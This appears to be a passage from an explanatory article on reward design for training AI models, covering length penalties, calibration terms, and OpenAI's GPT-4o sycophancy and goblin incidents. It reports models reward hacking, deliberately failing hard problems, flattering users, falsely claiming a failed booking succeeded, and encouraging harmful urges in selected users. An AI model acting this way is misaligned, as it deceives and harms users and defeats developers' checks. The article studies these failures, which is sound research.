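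Adding a checklist of what the user had asked for, scored by the share of items present, created a new form of reward hacking. In one prompt, the user asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The policy also put a solid toy horse on the table, probably because this made the toys easier for the judge to recognise.

A second checklist therefore penalised unwanted content. When the team applied it to every prompt, it removed harmless background details and left one image with a plain white background. They fixed this with a gate that applied the checklist only to prompts that called for strict adherence.

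The policy still found ways to exploit the preference score, such as adding garbled text or making illustrations look like photographs. The team built a detector for each of these habits and gave the detectors a veto over the preference score:

z_new = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score after separate normalisation, and v is 1 if a relevant detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise. An attractive image with a z of 1.5 drops to 0 if it contains garbled text. An image with a z of −0.5 stays at −0.5 whether or not a detector finds a problem. Avoiding the habit earns no bonus, so the policy can't raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks.

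The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's. The columns are for two preference models, one trained on the team's own votes and a public one called PickScore.

| Training reward | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| With checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| With gated checklist of unwanted content | 64.2% | 58.1% |
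| With detector scores added to the sum | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| With detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The last two rows also include both checklists. A veto worked much better than adding the detector scores to the sum, but it did not improve the overall win rate over using no detectors. It changed the kind of images the policy made, with more wins for clean text and fewer for composition. Averaging the weights of the policies trained with and without the veto produced the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%.

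User votes on a public leaderboard support the main result. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with both checklists and no detectors. The averaged model reached 1,202, but the 12-point difference is within the margin of error. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once and reported the best checkpoint's scores on the same prompts they had used to choose it, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

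### Correctness and stated confidence

When a verifier can check the answer, developers can also reward the policy for stating its confidence accurately. The verifier's score alone treats a confident mistake and an admitted guess alike. A calibration term distinguishes them. The policy states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

R = c − w × (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is known as the Brier score and is a common way to grade forecasts.

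If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p. At that point it is

p − w × p × (1 − p)

With a weight of 1, this simplifies to p², so the policy gains from being correct more often as well as from stating its confidence accurately.

A higher weight can make deliberate failure the best strategy. Suppose w is 2 and the policy has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If it tries and accurately states a confidence of 0.3, its average reward is 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or −0.12. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. The wrong answer is perfectly calibrated, but the policy has learned not to attempt hard problems. With a weight of 1, the average reward for trying would be 0.09, so trying would still be better.

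## Rewards and penalties for length and format

Training against a reward model usually makes answers longer, because most reward models give longer answers higher scores. Some of this is justified, since a longer answer can contain more information. But a policy can also raise its score with padding, so many developers add a term for length.

### How much of the gain from RLHF is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack), and conversations with machine-made preferences (RLCD). They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the scores within each bin. If training had improved the content, the later answers should have scored higher than earlier answers of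 the same length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
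| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length explained a smaller share of the gain on Stack, partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before training.

For the last row, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens, L, and a target, T:

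R = 1 − |L/T − 1|

Rewarding length alone did about as well as using the learned reward. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it discourages repetition and so pushes the policy to lengthen its answers with description. Without the penalty, answers were longer but won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

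The preference data lean only slightly towards longer answers, so the reward models seem to exaggerate the pattern. The team tracked how confidently a reward model predicted the preferred answer in each training pair. Most predictions stayed near 50%, and the confident ones, including those that were wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. The reward model had apparently learned a lot from a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

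Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on the balanced reward model beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons, and its answers were 148 tokens long instead of 257. A reward model can therefore predict preferences less accurately and still train a better policy, if some of its earlier accuracy came from length.

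### Penalties and targets

The simplest correction is a linear penalty:

R = r − αL

Singhal and colleagues tried a version that scales with the spread of the rewards, s, and a maximum length, N:

R = r + s × (1 − L/N)

On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty did not raise the reward. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. The target-length formula can also serve as an added term, and it penalises answers that are too short or too long.

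*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves length alone until an answer approaches the limit. With a hard limit M and a buffer C, the term is

0, if L ≤ M − C

(M − C − L) / C, if M − C < L ≤ M

−1, if L > M

DAPO's maths runs limited answers to 20,480 tokens, with a soft penalty that grew over the last 4,096. This was meant to reduce noise in the reward, because a sound argument that hit the limit would otherwise get the same punishment as a wrong one. Leaving truncated answers out of the update raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty then raised it to 41%. The team added these changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

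DAPO also changed how GRPO averages the loss, which affects length but is not a reward term. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a bad 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a bad 1,000-token answer. This weakens the correction for long, repetitive text. DAPO averages over all tokens instead, which added only one point of accuracy but made length grow more steadily.

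Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compare each answer with the shortest and longest answers to the same prompt:

m = 0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer gets the length score m, which is positive for lengths in the shorter half of the range. A wrong answer gets the smaller of m and 0, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. This term slowed early learning, so the team added it only after a first phase of training.

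The table shows three of these designs applied to the same four answers. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The linear penalty is 0.15 per 1,000 tokens, the soft penalty starts at 8,000 tokens and reaches −1 at 10,000, and the Kimi term has a weight of 1. The numbers in brackets are GRPO advantages.

| Answer | Linear penalty | Soft penalty near the limit | Kimi k1.5 term |
|---|---|---|---|
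| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 (1.35) | 1.00 (1.34) | 1.38 (1.49) |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens | −0.35 (−0.09) | 0.50 (0.45) | 0.50 (0.23) |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.15 (0.19) | 0 (−0.45) | 0 (−0.50) |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | −1.35 (−1.46) | −0.50 (−1.34) | −0.50 (−1.22) |

All three reinforce the short correct answer most. The linear penalty also reinforces the short wrong answer and discourages the long correct one. In this group, it scores the short wrong answer above the long correct one at any weight above 0.125 per 1,000 tokens.

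If all four answers were wrong, each of these designs would reinforce the two short ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticises the Kimi term because a policy can then gain reward by ending its attempts early. DAPO avoids the problem by dropping every group in which all the answers are wrong or all are correct. Many later designs apply the length term only to correct answers, and *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also guarantees each correct answer a minimum reward.

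### A separate length output that training discards

*ODIN* (2024) corrects the reward model instead of adding a term to its score. The reward model gets two heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (H). The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so together they still have to predict people's choices. A second loss separates them:

|correlation of Q with L| − (correlation of H with L)

Minimising this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. A third loss keeps the two heads' weights at right angles so that they rely on different features. During reinforcement learning, the code uses only the quality head's score, Q, as the reward.

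In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. On pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than chance. The quality head may still favour the longer answer in a pair because longer answers were often better in the data. Another possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, so the head can still prefer longer answers to the same prompt.

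The team compared policies of the same average length because the judge, GPT-4, also tends to favour longer answers. Policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model at all but the shortest lengths, even when those policies also had clipping, a linear length penalty and more tuning. The linear penalty alone helped, but less than ODIN. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers at each of three lengths, and the gap widened as answers got longer.

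### Fewer tokens in reasoning models

A verifier's score does not depend on length, but reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer. Developers of reasoning models therefore use length terms mainly to save compute.

Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters using several length-control methods at many strengths. In many settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the largest model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer and 19.5% with over 12,000. The pattern also appeared on coding problems, but one model did as well or slightly better without any length control.

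As reasoning got longer, the policy's most frequent answer to each problem kept getting more accurate, even where single answers got worse. Single answers could get worse because longer reasoning also made them vary more. A developer who takes a majority vote over many sampled answers may therefore want less length control than one who samples a single answer.

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced token use without adding a length term to the reward. During training, the policy solved three problems in one response under a shared limit, for example 5,120 tokens. The reward covered only correctness and format, but wasting tokens on the first problem could leave too few for the third. When the trained models solved problems one at a time, a 4-billion-parameter model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and was more accurate on all five maths benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter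 model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by 6.7 points on AIME 2025 and 3.8 points on MATH-500. In the team's comparison runs, explicit length penalties led to truncated, wrong answers.

A penalty can also target the parts of the reasoning that matter least. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every step produced the shortest answers but substantially hurt performance on AIME. Penalising unimportant steps more heavily gave an average accuracy of 46.5% with 4,367 tokens, compared with 46.3% and 5,499 tokens when the penalty was spread evenly.

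### Collapse into very short answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared 11 reward designs by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on maths problems. The table shows results after 1,200 steps, or 1,000 for the accuracy-only reward.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
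| No training | 88.8% | 5,553 | 30.0% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy only | 88.8% | 4,091 | 33.3% | 56.2% |
| Linear penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers | 84.4% | 2,255 | 10.0% | 33.2% |
| Adaptive bonus for short correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 | 36.7% | 55.3% |

With the linear penalty, the model looked fine at step 400, with 86.8% accuracy and 41% fewer tokens than before training, but it later collapsed into answers too short to solve the problems. Runs with much smaller weights on the length of wrong answers, down to 0.01, also collapsed. These runs are weaker evidence because their printed formula has the opposite sign to the description and would penalise short wrong answers instead of long ones.

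GRPO's normalisation keeps advantages bounded even when answers are similar in length, and in a group of two they are always 1 and −1. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' explanation of the collapse, which is that advantages grow without limit as lengths converge. However, the advantage per token of length difference does grow. When all the answers in a group are wrong and differ by only ten tokens, the shortest is reinforced as strongly as if it were a thousand tokens shorter. The penalty's weight cancels in such groups, which is why even a small weight can do so much harm.

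The same thing can happen in groups where every answer is correct, so limiting the length term to correct answers doesn't fully solve the problem. The table's result for the fixed bonus is from the better of two runs. In the other run, which differed only in its random seed, accuracy fell to 59.6% and answers shrank to 591 tokens.

The adaptive version measures length against a budget that follows the average length of recent correct answers. It raises the bonus slowly and cuts it when accuracy drops by 2 points or more. On MATH-500, the model trained this way used 62% fewer tokens than the untrained model with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but its accuracy on level 5, the hardest level, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Lee and colleagues tested only one model size and few seeds.

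Penalising the length of wrong answers may be safer when training drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Nohara and colleagues based their set-up on DAPO, which drops such groups. One of their methods, the adaptive length penalty (ALP), also penalises the length of wrong answers, yet they describe a gradual trade-off between length and accuracy.

Length rewards can also make training discourage correct answers. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) gave 1 point to correct answers up to the median length of the group's correct answers, 0.5 to longer correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct and half of those are long. The average reward is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 16, or 0.56, so every long correct answer scores below average and training makes it less probable. With this reward, this happens when more than two thirds of the answers are correct.

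In Vollmer's run, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in 40 steps, then fell to 34.3% by step 78 as more groups passed the threshold. The fix sets the advantage of a correct answer to zero whenever it would be negative. Vollmer used it for later models but did not repeat this run, so the drop may have had other causes.

Answers can also become very short when the reward has no length term. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO because the policy could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. Adding a rubric reward for reasoning steps without a length penalty made answers grow without limit. Using the rubric reward and a length penalty together kept the length stable.

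### Adjusting the term to the problem

A fixed penalty reduces accuracy most on hard problems, where the policy needs more reasoning. In Lee's comparison, the fixed bonus lowered scores by 4.4 points on MATH-500 and by 22 points on OlympiadBench. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives this mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one reason simple length penalties reduce accuracy.

ALP adjusts the penalty with the share of correct answers in the group, p. With c as the correctness score and G answers per group, the reward is

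R = c − β × L × max(p, 1/G)

With 16 answers per problem, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a problem the policy always solves as on one it never solves. Long reasoning is therefore penalized less on hard problems, but it is never rewarded.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) lets the length term change sign. It sorts the answers to each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The term rewards length if the longer half is more accurate, for example if three of the four longer answers are correct but only one of the four shorter ones is. It rewards brevity if the shorter half is more accurate and has no effect if the two are equal. With so few answers per group, the term will sometimes reward the wrong direction by chance.

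According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL turns off its length penalty when accuracy in a batch drops, and Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening so that length does not collapse early in training.

### Format and language

A format reward usually adds a fixed amount to the score when a program finds the required markers, such as tags around the reasoning or a box around the final answer. The markers also help the verifier find the answer. In R1's reasoning stage, DeepSeek combined the format reward with rewards for correctness and language. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek could add preference scores later only because the model could already reason well.

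*DeepSeek-R1* reports a slight drop in coding scores with the language bonus, but the result comes from a smaller Qwen model trained to imitate R1, so the effect on R1 itself may differ.

Policies often learn format before they learn to solve harder problems. One likely reason is that the same format rule applies to every prompt, so each success helps on all the others. The policy also tends to follow the format by chance from the start. If 30% of answers follow the format and 1% are correct, the format score varies within 99.7% of groups of 16 answers, while the correctness score varies within only 15%. If the verifier can't parse an answer without the markers, the policy also has to learn the format before it can get any reward for correctness. The order can reverse when the task is easy, as in the tool-calling run where correctness levelled off first.

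When easy format tasks dominate the training data, accuracy on harder tasks can fall, as Vollmer found in an earlier stage of the same project. About 75% of the prompts tested formatting, instruction following or tool calls, the rest were maths, and the reward favoured brevity. After 198 steps, accuracy on an instruction-following test had risen from 71.1% to 84.5%, but it had fallen from 60% to 40% on AIME and from 52.0% to 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, where answers were about a fifth as long as before. Vollmer's explanation is that the policy learned to answer science questions with the short checklists that worked for formatting tasks.

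### Does reward hacking move to other features?

Correcting for length removes one error from the reward, but the policy can still exploit the others. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of reward-shaping methods, ODIN prevented reward hacking no better than the ordinary score did. Reward hacking can also produce short answers, such as the summaries without numbers that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

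A length term can also create a new problem that then needs its own term. *REA-RL* (2025) aims to stop its length reward from favouring short answers in which the model never checks its work. It therefore counts words such as "wait", "check" and "but", and penalises answers whose density of these words, D, is in the lowest fifth:

min(0, D / D₂₀ − 1)

D₂₀ is the density at the 20% mark. An answer with half that density loses 0.5. Answers above the mark gain nothing, which limits the incentive to add more of these words. A policy could still avoid the penalty by writing "wait" without checking anything.

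There is also evidence that removing length bias improves answers. On Stack, training with Singhal's balanced reward model produced shorter answers that the judges preferred, and people preferred ODIN's answers to others of similar length. ODIN's policies also kept their scores on four general benchmarks. These results are compatible with Fu's because ODIN's team chose the best policies from many runs at each length, while Fu and colleagues examined the result of training for a full pass through the data with a weak KL penalty. Correcting for length can improve the best policy that training reaches, but developers still need to stop training before the policy exploits the reward model's remaining errors.

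## Rewards for user approval and personality in ChatGPT

Companies rarely disclose the rewards they use to train their products, so most evidence about added terms comes from experiments. OpenAI has made two exceptions. In 2025, it linked a sudden increase in ChatGPT's flattery partly to a reward based on users' ratings. In 2026, it traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a playful personality.

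### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After monitoring usage over the weekend, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

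OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes that it tests separately and then combines. This one included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

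Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation, because the company did not publish the weights, describe the primary signal or say how it turned ratings into a reward. The rollback also removed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against these results and decided to release the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

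The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. If users rated flattery highly, training would increase flattery, and this would look like an improvement in the test. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and that behaviour problems can block a release even when A/B results are good.

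### How two harmless changes can add up

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how the combination could have worked. Suppose the reward is

R = p × q + w × u

where q is the primary score, u is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and p and w are their weights. A candid answer has a q of 0.70 and a u of 0.50. A flattering one has a q of 0.60 and a u of 0.80. The last column of the table gives the share of flattering answers under the best policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, if the starting model writes both answers equally often.

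| Change | p | w | Reward, candid | Reward, flattering | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 12% |
| Ratings added | 1 | 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 38% |
| Primary signal weakened | 0.6 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.360 | 23% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.560 | 57% |

The two changes together reverse the ranking, but neither does alone. The ratings have a modest weight, but they differ three times as much between the two answers as the primary scores do. Adding only the ratings triples the share of flattering answers, even though the candid answer still has the higher reward. A developer who checks only which answer scores higher would miss this increase.

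### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has published an experiment with a similar reward, including the weight given to each reward term. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people leave on only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict the chance of a heart, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run. The team compared the trained versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

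| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 answers. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The policy learned to say goodbye early, and at the higher weight it sometimes did so turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

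The heart model also sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the other two reward models to compensate, but each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the prompts used for hearts apparently had no helpfulness score to count against a premature goodbye. The team suggested a gate that would apply the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test it.

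Before deployment, however, the heart model had looked reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. Those versions had not been trained directly on hearts, so their training had not directly rewarded them for exploiting the model's errors.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the user wanted help with a booking but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

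In another scenario, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the untrained model's. An A/B test that averages over all users would probably miss this pattern too.

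Mixing in safety data made little difference, even when it supplied 75% of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the lies, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

These experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it does so with real people. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected problems, and the simulated users' instructions determined which answers earned good ratings.

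### When training increases agreement

Paid raters can also favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and the preference models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a policy more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it in a share a of its answers. Under the best policy with a KL penalty, that share changes by

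a × (1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement therefore increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, and the increase in percentage points is largest when the starting model is unsure. For example, if m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed half the time ends up agreeing 67% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time reaches only 2%.

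The team then took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling chose agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

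The same analysis gives the smallest correction that prevents agreement from increasing. It subtracts

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

from the reward of agreeing answers to prompts that contain a false belief, and nothing if m₁ is already the smaller. The hard part is detecting agreement, because an answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction.

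Newer evidence suggests that human preferences explain only part of the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three public datasets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. It also depended a lot on the source of the ratings. For false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by chatbot users but −2.3 points in one designed to capture diverse values.

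Rewards for pleasant traits can have a similar effect. The team asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on rubrics for 20 values, and on opposite rubrics for comparison. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values led to unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics. This 3-point gap, up from 0.3 points at step 10, is still small, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

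The same work found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points and was largest for GPT-4o Mini. This is relevant to OpenAI's suspicion about memory, but the profiles were synthetic, so real memories may have a different effect. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

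### The goblin habit

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality. One option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercut pretension with humour. OpenAI rewarded this style during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how that reward also encouraged metaphors about goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" several times asked colleagues to include it in their check of verbal habits. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

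Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions each as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt could explain some of this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Such a comparison requires a separate score for each reward.

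The evidence is more specific than in the GPT-4o case because it identifies one reward and compares answers to the same task. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the score difference or explain why the reward favoured creatures. The scorer may have treated them as a sign of playfulness.

### How the habit spread to other answers

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if they had tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% of the others. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. Another part of training could also have caused both increases.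 Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would show whether the reward was responsible, but OpenAI reports no such run.

The word "goblin" also spread through reused training data. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once a reward has made goblins more common in answers, some of these examples mention them, and training on those examples makes the word more likely even where no reward favours it. The next round of answers contains more goblins, and some of those answers end up in later training data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

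OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people began discussing this instruction before OpenAI published its explanation.

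A rewarded style can do more damage when an answer has to follow a strict structure. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a policy that wrote software tools. Early in training, code with several helper functions tended to earn more reward because it worked better. By step 6, the policy was writing such elaborate code that the tool's declared name no longer matched any function in it. A separate count of mismatched names made the problem obvious, while the total reward did not.

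### Experiments on containing a habit

Outside researchers can't rerun OpenAI's training, but they have reproduced parts of the pattern. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using the same system prompt for every example. They measured how often the word appeared under that prompt and others. The first row of the table shows the results for a generic prompt, "You are a helpful assistant".

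| Training | Qwen3-4B, same prompt | Qwen3-4B, other prompts | Llama 3.1-8B, same prompt | Llama 3.1-8B, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin examples only | 56.0% | 39.4% | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| With KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| With replayed answers | 62.7% | 4.0% | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The KL penalty in the second row keeps answers written without a system prompt close to the original model's. The replay method mixes the original model's answers, also written without a system prompt, into the training data. With either method, the habit appeared mostly under the prompt used to train it.

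Habits learned under more distinctive prompts usually spread less. After training with a playful-mentor prompt, which resembles OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. Earlier training could remove most of this gap. When the team first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt and then trained it under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This fits OpenAI's account of reused data, because a habit that already appears in a model's ordinary answers is harder to confine later. However, the goblin experiments used only imitation, so they do not show how far a reward alone would have spread the word.

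Zhao and colleagues tested the KL penalty in reinforcement learning on coding problems, using a grader with a flaw the policy could exploit. With standard GRPO, the policy exploited the flaw in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. Penalising drift in answers written without a system prompt cut the rate to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested. With this penalty, accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% for standard GRPO and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty with the same nominal weight also stopped the exploit, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

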